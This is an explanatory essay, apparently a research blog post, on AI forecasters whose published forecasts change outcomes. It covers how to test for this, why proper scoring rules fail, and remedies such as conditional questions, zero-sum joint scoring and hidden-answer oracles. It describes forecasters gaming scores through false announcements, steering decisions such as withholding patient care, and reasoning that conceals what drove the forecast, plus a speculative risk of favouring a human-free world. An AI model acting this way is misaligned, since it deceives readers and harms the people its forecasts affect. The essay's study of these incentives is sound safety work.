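A good way to combine questions is to divide the average change in the forecast by the average change that would have been correct, after reversing the signs of both on questions where the forecast should go down. Averaging the shares of individual questions is a mistake, because if the fixed point is only 1 point from the private forecast, a random change of 5 points gives a share of 5 or −5.

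### How many questions the test needs

The test needs far fewer questions than an audit of benchmark records, because the tester compares forecasts with each other and doesn't have to wait for outcomes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question, rather than comparing two overall averages, and calculating in advance whether a test is large enough. Suppose the change from the private to the published forecast has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 5 points, the tester needs

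n = 7.84 × 0.10²/0.05² ≈ 32 questions.

If the tester used different questions for the two versions, and forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, each version would need about 390 questions.

For questions like the one about the bill, a change of 5 points corresponds to a share of 0.25. Thirty-two questions are therefore enough to detect a forecaster that includes a quarter of its effect, but distinguishing a share of 0.4 from 0.5 would take about 200 questions.

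Some of the variation comes from the system giving different answers to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from the variation between questions and shows that averaging repeated answers can make a paired comparison several times more precise. For example, if single answers vary by 6 points, averaging five per version would reduce the number of questions needed from 32 to about 14. Rewording questions doesn't replace finding new ones, because eight wordings of each of four questions still cover only four situations. The tester should therefore treat each question, rather than each wording, as the unit when calculating the uncertainty.

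A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the forecaster ignores its influence. To show that, the tester has to decide beforehand what share of the effect is small enough to count as none. With a limit of 0.1 in either direction, which is 2 points in the bill example, the test needs about 215 questions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that includes such limits and two other checks. One is to run the same version twice, which should produce no difference. The other is to make a change whose effect the tester already knows. For instance, the tester could add to the prompt that there is a 25% chance the government will withdraw the bill before the vote, which should lower a 20% forecast to 15%. If the test doesn't detect this change, it would probably also miss a 5-point allowance for readers'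 reactions.

### When the prompt itself moves the forecast

Language models often change their answers when the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first result may not reflect gender bias. They recommend comparing any change of interest with a paraphrase that alters about as many words. In the five-version test, this means rewording the private version by about as much as the published versions differ from it.

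Averaging changes in both directions largely cancels out random reactions to wording, but not consistent ones. For example, a model that becomes more cautious when it learns that people will read its forecast may move closer to 50%. For the bill, the fixed point is also in that direction, so caution would look like accounting for the forecast's effect on readers. The tester should therefore include questions where the correct change is away from 50%. With f(p) = 0.30 − 0.50p, for example, the forecast should fall from 30% to 20%.

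Some questions should also have outcomes that readers can't affect, such as the result of a closed vote that nobody has counted yet. If mentioning publication in the prompt changes the forecasts on those questions, it does so for some reason other than the forecasts' influence on readers.

Changing one detail may also change what a model assumes about the rest of the situation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that researchers can't hide the treatment from a language model as they can from a person, and that the model may fill in new background to fit it. In one study it describes, simulated shoppers became more likely to buy a product as its price rose, at least at first. Similarly, a model told that a million people will read a forecast about a bill may infer that the bill is important and has strong support. Every version, including the private one, should therefore describe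 the same million people and change only what they will see.

### Suspicion and disbelief

Emphasising who will read the forecast can lead the model to reason about why the reader matters. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which they could keep points or contribute them to a shared pool. When both players had instructions to maximise their own points, GPT-4o contributed 3.0 more points per round, out of 10, if told that its opponent was GPT-4o rather than "another AI agent".

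The prompt repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on this, noting the "SEVENTH reminder" in one game. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating them and no longer asked for reasons, and GPT-4o's difference fell to 0.1 points. Because they made these changes together, it isn't clear which mattered. A forecasting test should mention the audience once, in the same plain terms as the rest of the prompt.

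An operator can make the test more natural by running it on real questions. It would change only the line in its usual prompt about whether the forecast will be published, then publish or withhold the forecast to match. The system would have less reason to suspect a test, and the operator wouldn't have to deceive it.

A system might also reasonably discount the bill's response function, since few real forecasts would move a bill's chances by 5 points for every 10. If it estimates the feedback strength at 0.29 instead, the fixed point is 0.20/0.71, or about 0.28. The system that scored a share of 0.4 may therefore have included the full effect implied by its own estimate.

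To check, the tester can ask the system in separate conversations how likely the bill is to pass if supporters see a forecast of 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The answers give the system's estimate of the response function. If its published forecast is a fixed point of that estimated function, so that the bill's chance after supporters see the forecast equals the forecast, the system accounts for its influence but estimates the strength of that influence differently from the tester. If the answers match the stated function and the published forecast is still 28%, the forecast doesn't fully reflect the system's own estimates.

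### What the written reasoning leaves out

Looking for a passage about readers in a system's written reasoning is an unreliable test of whether its forecast includes its own effect, because the reasoning may not show what influenced the forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting, questions with several news articles each, and removed one article at a time. The forecast's stated probability changed by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

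The true share of removals that change the forecast by more than 5 points may be lower than the observed 35%. Sarfati and colleagues averaged only three answers per prompt, so some of the changes could be random variation. If answers to the same prompt vary by 6 points, about 31% of removals would appear to change the forecast by more than 5 points even if no article mattered.

The model mentioned evidence more often when the researchers had planted it. On 81% of questions, the misleading article they added changed the forecast and the model cited it. On only 2.5%, the model adopted the false evidence without mentioning it. The experiments don't show whether the model would also mention the influence of a sentence in the prompt about the forecast's audience. That sentence could stand out, as the planted article does, or it could affect the forecast without being mentioned, as one of several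 ordinary articles can.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model's answer was correct. Across both experiments, changes in the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.565 with changes in the forecast. In the experiment with removed articles, the correlation for changes in the written reasoning was only 0.215. A probe might therefore help an operator find out what influenced a forecast, but only if the operator can see the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually allow.

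The model's answer may also be largely fixed before it starts to reason. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with about the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. But these are small models answering open-ended questions, and reasoning may matter more for the largest systems or for a calculation like the one for the bill.

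A system could write a paragraph about how supporters will react to the forecast and still give the same number it would have given without that paragraph. It could also adjust for their reaction without mentioning it. The tester should therefore score the forecasts and use the reasoning only for clues about what went wrong. If the system allows reasoning to be turned off, the tester can also run the private and published versions without it to see whether the written reasoning contributes to the adjustment.

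## What rewarding accuracy does when the forecaster can affect the outcome

A forecaster that can predict how readers will react can find the number that will still be correct after they react, but it can also find the number that will get the best score, which is usually different. Making a forecaster account for its influence therefore carries a risk. A forecaster that ignores its influence makes errors, but it can't use that influence to improve its score.

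### Three forecasts for the same bill

If an event has probability q after someone announces p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is 50% and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first term, so its best announcement is q, but one with influence can also reduce the second by making the event easier to predict.

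For the bill with the response function f(p) = 0.20 + 0.50p, the correct public forecast is 40%, and its expected score is 0.24. A forecaster that ignores its influence announces 20%, which gives the bill a 30% chance and an expected score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. Announcing 0% gives the bill a 20% chance and an expected score of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. This is the best possible score, because lower scores are better and the expected score for this bill is 0.20 + 0.10p. The score therefore rewards ignoring the influence over forecasting correctly, and rewards falsely announcing 0% over both. Announcing 0% also gives the bill half the chance it would have after the correct forecast.

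A forecast that leaves out its own influence doesn't always score better than the correct forecast. The table adds a more popular bill and the measles outbreak from earlier, with expected scores in brackets.

| Response function | Forecast that ignores its influence | Correct forecast | Best-scoring announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill: 0.20 + 0.50p | 20% (0.22) | 40% (0.24) | 0% (0.20) |
| More popular bill: 0.40 + 0.50p | 40% (0.28) | 80% (0.16) | 100% (0.10) |
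| Outbreak: 0.60 − 0.50p | 60% (0.30) | 40% (0.24) | 42.5% (0.239) |

For the popular bill and the outbreak, a forecaster trying to score well has a strong incentive to stop ignoring its influence. In the outbreak case, doing so would bring its forecast within only 2.5 points of the correct one. The incentive to give a false forecast is much stronger when forecasts are self-fulfilling, because the forecaster can then make the outcome more certain.

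A tester can look for this by measuring the share of its own effect that a forecaster includes in its forecast. In the best-scoring announcements, that share is −1 for the first bill and 1.5 for the popular one. A forecaster that moves its forecasts the wrong way on unlikely self-fulfilling events, and too far on likely ones, is probably choosing them to raise its score.

### Why proper scoring rules stop working

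Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. (Under a strictly proper rule, the true belief scores better in expectation than any other forecast when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.) For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they proved that some response function has that probability as its only fixed point and a feedback strength below 1, yet a different announcement scores better. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth response function is chosen at random, the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0 or 1.

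A small step away from the fixed point shows why. If the forecaster announces 39% for the first bill instead of 40%, the bill's chance becomes 39.5%. The forecast is off by half a percentage point, which adds 0.000025 to the expected score. But the outcome is also slightly more predictable, which subtracts 0.001025, or 41 times as much. The penalty for error grows with the square of the step, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to the step, so a small enough step in the right direction lowers the expected score. Under the Brier score, the exceptions are fixed points at exactly 50% and those where the response function is flat, as it is for Merton's bank at 10% and 90%.

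Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how far the best-scoring announcement can stray. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, if b is the greatest feedback strength anywhere on the response function (ignoring its sign), then

- the announcement differs from the event's resulting probability by at most b × |p − 0.5|
- it differs from the fixed point by at most b/(1 − b) × |p − 0.5|, provided b is below 1.

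With a feedback strength of 0.02, both limits are about 1 percentage point at most. At 0.10, they are 5 and 5.6 points. At 0.50, they are 25 and 50 points, and the first bill comes close to both, at 20 and 40 points. So the danger is small for most public forecasts of elections or treaties, and much larger when a company reads a forecast about its own product before making a decision about that product.

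In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random response functions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance across all five outcomes. The trend lines that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted imply an average influence of about 0.56, on a scale where the bill's influence would be 0.50. Errors this large are therefore plausible only where forecasts have an unusually strong effect.

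### Changing the scoring rule

Some scoring rules do more to discourage false announcements. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. For the first bill, the best announcement under this rule is about 18%, which makes the bill's actual chance of passing 29%. That is better than announcing 0%, but it is still 11 points too low and almost the same as the forecast of a system that ignores its influence.

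For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable rule can make the error as small as the operator likes. Under their rule, the penalty for a mistake rises exponentially with the probability. For the bill, a rule of this kind that limits the error to 1 percentage point would reward announcing 42%, and the bill would then have a 41% chance of passing.

The rule penalises the same small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained with it might learn very little about events with a probability near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee penalises mistakes unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

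Results with milder rules suggest that this would matter in practice. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by Mantic, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic rule, perhaps because the Brier score has a maximum penalty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper rules as rewards for the same model. All five reward honesty in theory, but they produced different forecasters. Training with the Brier score led to the best Brier scores, and training with the logarithmic rule led to the best calibration.

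The exponential rule also favours some outcomes over others when there are several fixed points. For Merton's bank, which has fixed points at 10%, 50% and 90%, the version described here gives its best expected score for announcing a 90% chance of failure. The operator could reverse the rule to favour 10%, but would then have to decide which outcome to favour for each question. For questions with three or more outcomes, such as an election with three candidates, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

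### What training teaches

Training on settled questions can't reward a model for changing an outcome, but it also leaves open what the model will do once people read its forecasts. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), describe several things such a model might learn, all of which fit the training data equally well:

- It might predict what will really happen, and answer 40% for the bill.
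- It might predict what would happen if it made no forecast, and answer 20%.
- It might expect some AI system to publish a forecast without recognising that system as itself. If it expects that system to announce 20%, it will answer 30%.

Training on live results changes the incentives in a way that depends on how the training uses those results. Suppose the operator publishes a forecast p, sees the result y (1 or 0), and adjusts the forecast slightly to reduce the Brier score (p − y)². The simplest method treats y as fixed, ignoring any effect of p on it. The slope of the score is then 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f(p)) over many results, where f(p) is the probability of the outcome when p is published. For the bill, the average slope at 20% is 2 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.20, so the method raises the forecast. The adjustments stop only when p = f(p), which happens at 40%.

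A method that also includes the forecast's effect on the outcome adds b(1 − 2p) to the slope. At a forecast of 20%, the slope becomes −0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = +0.10, so lowering the forecast reduces the score. From this starting point, the method moves the forecast towards 0%, while the first method moves it towards 40%.

Programmers call the first method a stop-gradient, after a function that makes an update treat part of a formula as constant. The forum post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) presents the result. The updates approach a fixed point reliably only if they start near it and the forecaster's influence isn't too strong. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a trained model may still pursue a different aim on new questions.

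The result also doesn't apply directly to language models, because they write their probabilities as text. Operators usually train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this training, if applied to the expected score, leads to the best-scoring announcement rather than the fixed point.

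That is true if each trial forecast gets its own outcome, but current methods typically compare several answers to the same question. Suppose a model usually answers 40% for the bill but sometimes answers 30%. If the operator publishes a 30% answer, the bill's chance falls to 35% and that answer's expected score is 0.23, better than the usual 0.24. But the model's 40% answers are scored on the same outcome and also have an expected score of 0.23, so the 30% answer gains no advantage. If the operator publishes a 40% answer instead, the 30% answer has an expected score of 0.25, worse than the 40% answer's 0.24. Comparing answers this way should therefore keep the model near the fixed point. Nobody seems to have tested this argument on a forecaster whose readers act on its forecasts.

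Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result about regret, which is how much better someone else could have expected to score on the same outcomes. A forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero only if its errors also shrink to zero. They also show that prices in a market settle close to a fixed point when each trader has little weight, because no single trader then gains much by moving the outcome.

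The incentive to change outcomes can return when an operator compares forecasters on different events. If two versions of a system forecast different sets of bills, the version that announces 20% will beat the version that announces 40% by 0.02 on average. An operator who keeps the better scorer will then keep the wrong one. Even with a feedback strength of 0.50, detecting this difference reliably would take about 1,700 bills per version, so this kind of selection would work slowly. A capable model could work out much faster, by reasoning, that announcing a lower probability improves its score. If an operator tells it to minimise its Brier score on a published forecast, its best announcement for this bill is 0%.

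Scoring repeated forecasts of the same event can also reward an agent for influencing it. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents to maximise their total score across several dates for each question. It uses settled questions, so an early forecast can't affect the result. But if the forecasts were live and public, an agent could gain by publishing a false forecast in the first week if that made the event easier to predict in every later week.

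### Whether current forecasters learn from live results

Most published methods for training AI forecasters still use questions that have already been settled. Mantic trained an open-weight OpenAI model on about 10,000 such questions, which raised its score on a Metaculus test from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. Mantic's earlier tournament entries used ordinary language models with no forecasting training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 examples drawn from past news. The accompanying post, *OpenForecaster*, explains that training on future events would mean waiting at least weeks for a useful signal.

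*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortened the wait by asking about the next day. Every evening the system collects 500 questions, has a model research and forecast them, and stores the forecasts. The following evening it looks up the results, calculates the Brier scores and updates the model. On average, about 36% of the results weren't available in time, and the system discarded those questions. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training.

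*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger system called EvoForesight, which writes questions from the daily news on 125 websites and learns from the results. It ranked first for three weeks in a row on FutureX, a benchmark of live questions.

This training has probably not taught either system to change outcomes. One of Han and colleagues' example questions is about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which no forecast can affect. Even on political questions, almost no one reads a forecast stored for a day on a research server. FutureWorld also scores four answers to each question against the same result, which should discourage false announcements even if people did react. For the same reasons, the models get almost no practice in accounting for their own influence. That would change if an operator trained a model on the forecasts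 it sells to clients and on what those clients then did.

An operator could also avoid rewarding outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecaster on scores for the quality of its reasoning, not on outcomes. A model trained this way can't raise its score by changing an event. But Han and colleagues object that such scores are only an indirect measure of accuracy, and a grader that overlooks readers' reactions could reward the model for overlooking them too.

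### Omission as a safeguard

A forecast that omits its own influence gives readers a wrong number, but some AI safety researchers would prefer a forecaster with this fault. Hudson and Treutlein call a forecaster "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its forecast and the world it is predicting. Such a system has no incentive to choose a forecast for its effects. They are concerned about systems far more capable than today's. They argue that a very powerful forecaster trying to make the world predictable might favor one in which all humans are dead. A false forecast about a bill would be a much milder result of the same incentive.

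Much of this debate goes back to Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about an imagined prediction machine, and the discussion that followed. Some readers argued that the machine would learn about itself as just another object in the world, with no reason to treat it specially. Others replied that the simplest way for a model to predict its own outputs is to reuse the machinery that produces them, which amounts to recognising itself. They added that if forecasts affected the training results, training would favour models that find fixed points. In the bill example, this is true only if training compares forecasts on the same outcome. If each forecast has its own outcome, training favours 0%.

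Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposed building a predictor with no concept of "me". It might read news stories about a prediction machine in Mexico and reason about that machine without concluding that it was the machine. Byrnes argued that such a system could not set out to manipulate anyone, because it would not know that its answers had effects. A commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safer, but objected that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system lacks self-knowledge. Knowing that it affects the world would also help a system predict the world, so training for accuracy may produce the self-knowledge the design is meant to exclude.

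That objection has become stronger since 2019. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about language models, and operators often tell them in prompts that they are AI forecasters. Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe themselves much as they describe AI in general, which suggests that their self-knowledge is still weak, but that weakness is not a dependable safeguard.

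Maxwell (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, argued that a predictor could make self-fulfilling forecasts without any concept of itself. It might believe that some machine's forecasts always come true, and keep revising its prediction until that machine's forecast and the outcome agree. Its operators might ask it the same question repeatedly, each time giving it the latest news, including reactions to its last answer. Self-fulfilling forecasts might also arise if two predictors read each other's forecasts.

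In the last case, the two predictors can together carry out repeated correction, even if each ignores its own influence and accounts only for the other's. This is useful for the bill, because their forecasts would approach the correct one of 40%. For Merton's bank, the same process could end at a 90% chance of failure, even though neither system was trying to cause that.

Maxwell's examples weaken the case for having forecasters ignore their own influence as a safeguard, particularly now that AI forecasters can read one another's work. Ignoring that influence also doesn't remove it, because readers still react to the forecast. It does prevent a forecaster from deliberately choosing a forecast for its effect on the score, but an operator can also discourage that by comparing forecasts only on the same outcomes and by asking for the probability that will be correct after publication rather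 than the one with the best expected score.

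## Asking questions whose answers the forecast cannot change

An operator who can't rely on a forecaster to account for its own influence can ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the forecast. For the bill, the operator could ask how likely it is to pass if its supporters run a large campaign, and how likely if they run a small one. Supporters who read the answers may change which campaign they run, but each campaign would still have the same chance of success.

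Suppose the bill has a 20% chance of passing with a small campaign and a 70% chance with a large one. If supporters run the large campaign with probability p after an overall forecast of p, and the small one otherwise, the bill's chance is 0.20(1 − p) + 0.70p = 0.20 + 0.50p, the same response function as before. A forecaster can find the correct overall forecast, 40%, only by working out how supporters will react, but the conditional forecasts of 20% and 70% are correct however supporters react.

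### Making the reaction part of the question

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) worked out when it is possible to ask a question whose answer the forecast cannot change. They call a question forecast-invariant if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the reaction to it is known.

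In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. No overall forecast can be correct, for the same reason as in the health ministry example. But a forecaster can correctly say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it.

The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed reaction, and if the reaction and the outcome share no hidden cause. To see why a hidden cause matters, suppose a ministry acts if the forecast is high or if hospitals send it alarming reports. If it acts after a low forecast, the reports must have been alarming, so an outbreak is more likely than if it had acted after a high one. The chance of an outbreak "if the ministry acts" therefore still depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues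 also prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome without going through the listed reaction, then for some patterns of response, no conditional forecast is correct.

Conditional forecasts are most useful to the people who decide how to react, such as the bill's supporters. Someone who wants to know the bill's overall chance of passing still has to estimate how likely the large campaign is, and that depends on what the supporters read.

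Forecasters can also limit their influence by predicting only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that kept to short horizons, over which new policies would have little effect. But this rules out the longer-range forecasts that policymakers need for planning.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

A conditional question stops the forecaster from changing the correct answer, but the forecaster can still influence which condition occurs. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a decision maker choosing between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the 50% action, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives that action 20%, the decision maker takes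 the other one, and the honest forecast of 25% has a better expected score of about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored, because the decision maker doesn't take that action.

Ordinary scoring rules can't solve this problem in general. Boeken and colleagues prove that any useful scoring rule of this kind will reward a false forecast under some way of choosing actions, even when the forecast is about the action that people take. Their proof uses a decision maker who picks the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to the truth. They offer two solutions, but both need more information than an ordinary scoring rule.

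**Paying for good decisions.** The decision maker can pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, a forecaster who steers the decision towards the worse action loses 0.25 on average. This payment alone doesn't reward accuracy, because the forecaster earns the same from any forecasts that lead to the better action. Boeken and colleagues therefore add an accuracy bonus, small enough that the forecaster can't earn more by steering the decision towards the worse action. For example, with a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), an honest forecaster earns 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average, and one who gives the false forecast earns about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

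To set the bonus, the decision maker has to know roughly how far apart the actions are. If the gap could be as small as one percentage point, the bonus has to be tiny. The decision maker also has to put a value on every outcome, which is much harder for a treaty than for an advertising campaign.

**Scoring only the error.** The ordinary Brier score also rewards a forecaster for making the event more predictable. Boeken and colleagues remove this reward by estimating only the penalty for announcing the wrong probability, using several outcomes that followed the same forecast and the same reaction. With two outcomes, their formula reduces to multiplying the errors:

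(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

If the outcomes are independent and each has probability q, this product averages (q − p)². The method also works for overall forecasts, if a correct one exists. For two bills like the one in the example, the expected penalty is 0 for announcing 40%, 0.01 for 20% and 0.04 for 0%. The ordinary Brier score ranks these forecasts in the opposite order.

The cases have to be alike. If an operator pairs very different bills at random, a forecaster can get an average penalty of zero by giving every bill the average pass rate. A hospital with thousands of similar patients could use this method, but it wouldn't work for a single treaty, which has only one outcome.

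### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the incentive to steer a decision towards a more predictable outcome by having two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. Steering raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither gains from it.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the hospital asks for a single probability, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the patient to be refused extra care. If it asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, a forecaster can say 90% without it and falsely say 95% with it. The hospital then withholds extra care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score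 is 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 expected from honest forecasts.

With two forecasters, Hudson has the hospital judge each option by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both say that patients with extra care have a 95% chance of dying, they tie. But if one changes its forecast to the true probability, 20%, the hospital provides the care, and that forecaster beats its rival by 0.75² = 0.56 on average. Exaggerating the benefits of a bad option fails too, because the hospital may choose it, and the rival can then win by giving the true probability.

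Hudson proves that when neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own answers, the decision maker takes the action they would take if they knew the true probabilities, and both forecasts for that action are correct. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind guarantees that result. Unlike rewarding forecasters for good decisions, zero-sum scoring doesn't require the decision maker to put a value on every outcome in advance.

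Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight background variables. Neural networks forecast the outcomes of each action, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately designed the training to reward networks for influencing the choice. Networks trained without competition became the most accurate on the actions taken, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

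A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward for steering, because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. An operator whose training method already ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome would therefore gain little from adding an identical rival. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward did.

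Hudson notes that the method still needs testing in more complex environments, ideally with real data, and that the theory assumes both forecasters have the same information. If one forecaster knows more than its rival about an option, it can gain by steering the decision towards that option. Two copies of the same model would have the same information, but a copy that expects the other to answer as it does will expect a tie whatever it says, so it has no incentive to be honest. This may be a real problem, because most models in the prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperated with a player whose decisions were identical to theirs.

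### What a condition causes and what it reveals

An honest conditional forecast can still mislead a decision maker. Alexander gives the example of Democrats who want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be the stronger presidential candidate. An AI might give Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Newsom 50%. It might reason that the party would nominate a socialist only during an economic crisis, which voters would blame on Donald Trump. Her nomination would then be a sign that the Democrats were likely to win anyway.

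The table uses made-up chances of winning to show how this could happen. In this example, the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez only in a crisis, and there is a 10% chance of a crisis if it nominates Newsom.

| Nominee | In a crisis | Without a crisis | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocasio-Cortez | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Newsom | 95% | 45% | 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50% |

Newsom is the stronger candidate in both situations, but the conditional forecasts are 40 points higher for Ocasio-Cortez. These forecasts are evidential, meaning that they include what a nomination reveals about the world. The party needs causal forecasts, which include only what the nomination would change.

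This problem also comes up in debates about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using betting markets on their results. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight compares conditional markets to observational studies, which can mistake correlation for causation. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight adds that a conditional probability describes what to expect after observing that something happened, which may differ from what would result from making it happen.

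Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, attributes the bias to information that arrives after the market sets its prices and then influences the decision. He proposes making some decisions at random and asking for forecasts conditional on a random decision. For example, a nomination decided by lottery would give no information about the economy.

Choosing actions at random can also remove the forecaster's incentive to steer the decision. Boeken and colleagues describe an earlier method that divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If the decision maker takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, the expected score is 0.9 × (S₁/0.9) + 0.1 × (S₂/0.1) = S₁ + S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the expected scores for the two actions before the division. Changing the probabilities doesn't change the total. But the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks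 worse. A funder might accept this for small grants, but a political party would not accept it when choosing a presidential candidate.

After Alexander sent FutureSearch a draft of his article, the company added explicitly causal forecasts. Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a similar example of the problem. Claude Opus 5 forecast a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the US legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Claude rated a pause very unlikely (1.5%) unless a shock prompted it, and the shock would probably involve such damage. A policymaker who saw only the two numbers might conclude that a pause causes disasters.

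For its causal forecasts, FutureSearch tells the system to imagine that it is in the room with the decision maker and will influence the decision. It then forecasts the outcome of each option separately, including how other people would react to the decision. According to FutureSearch's *Decision* documentation, users can replace these assumptions, for instance by specifying that a grant will be public. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends ordinary conditional forecasts for conditions that the user doesn't control.

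FutureSearch says that causal forecasts require a specific person who makes the decision, supplies the context, decides soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Deciding soon helps because it leaves less time for new information to arrive and cause Hanson's bias. The company says it has no general solution. It considers the forecasts about as good as a great human adviser's, but it bases this judgment on the system's reasoning, not on measured results.

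### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a different way to remove an oracle's incentive to influence readers. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, their setup hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the result and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, people read the answer but the oracle receives no score. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

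For the bill, this means forecasting 20%, so the method deliberately produces the omission error.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. When the forecast was public, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a public forecast, a public forecast of 6 raised its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones, where these formulas imply a typical error of about 4.4.

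An operator who has measured how the outcome responds to the published forecast can correct the forecast afterwards. For this company, the fixed point is 4.2/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5, so the operator would publish 10.5 instead of 6. This is probably the best use of the method for public forecasts, because the forecaster has no incentive to steer the outcome and the published number can still be correct. The operator needs a good estimate of the response.

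Readers sometimes want the uncorrected forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prompt them to prevent the harm. In the measles example, a health ministry would want to know that an outbreak has a 60% chance if nobody reacts.

The method needs many forecasts because the forecaster learns only from the hidden ones. If an operator hides 1% of them, collecting 10,000 training examples takes a million forecasts. The operator also has to find out what happened in each hidden case. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast.

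*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the system makes each forecast as if it will be hidden, though people can still read every one. But Hudson and Treutlein warn that the safety of such designs depends on the exact hypothetical situation used and how the model represents it.

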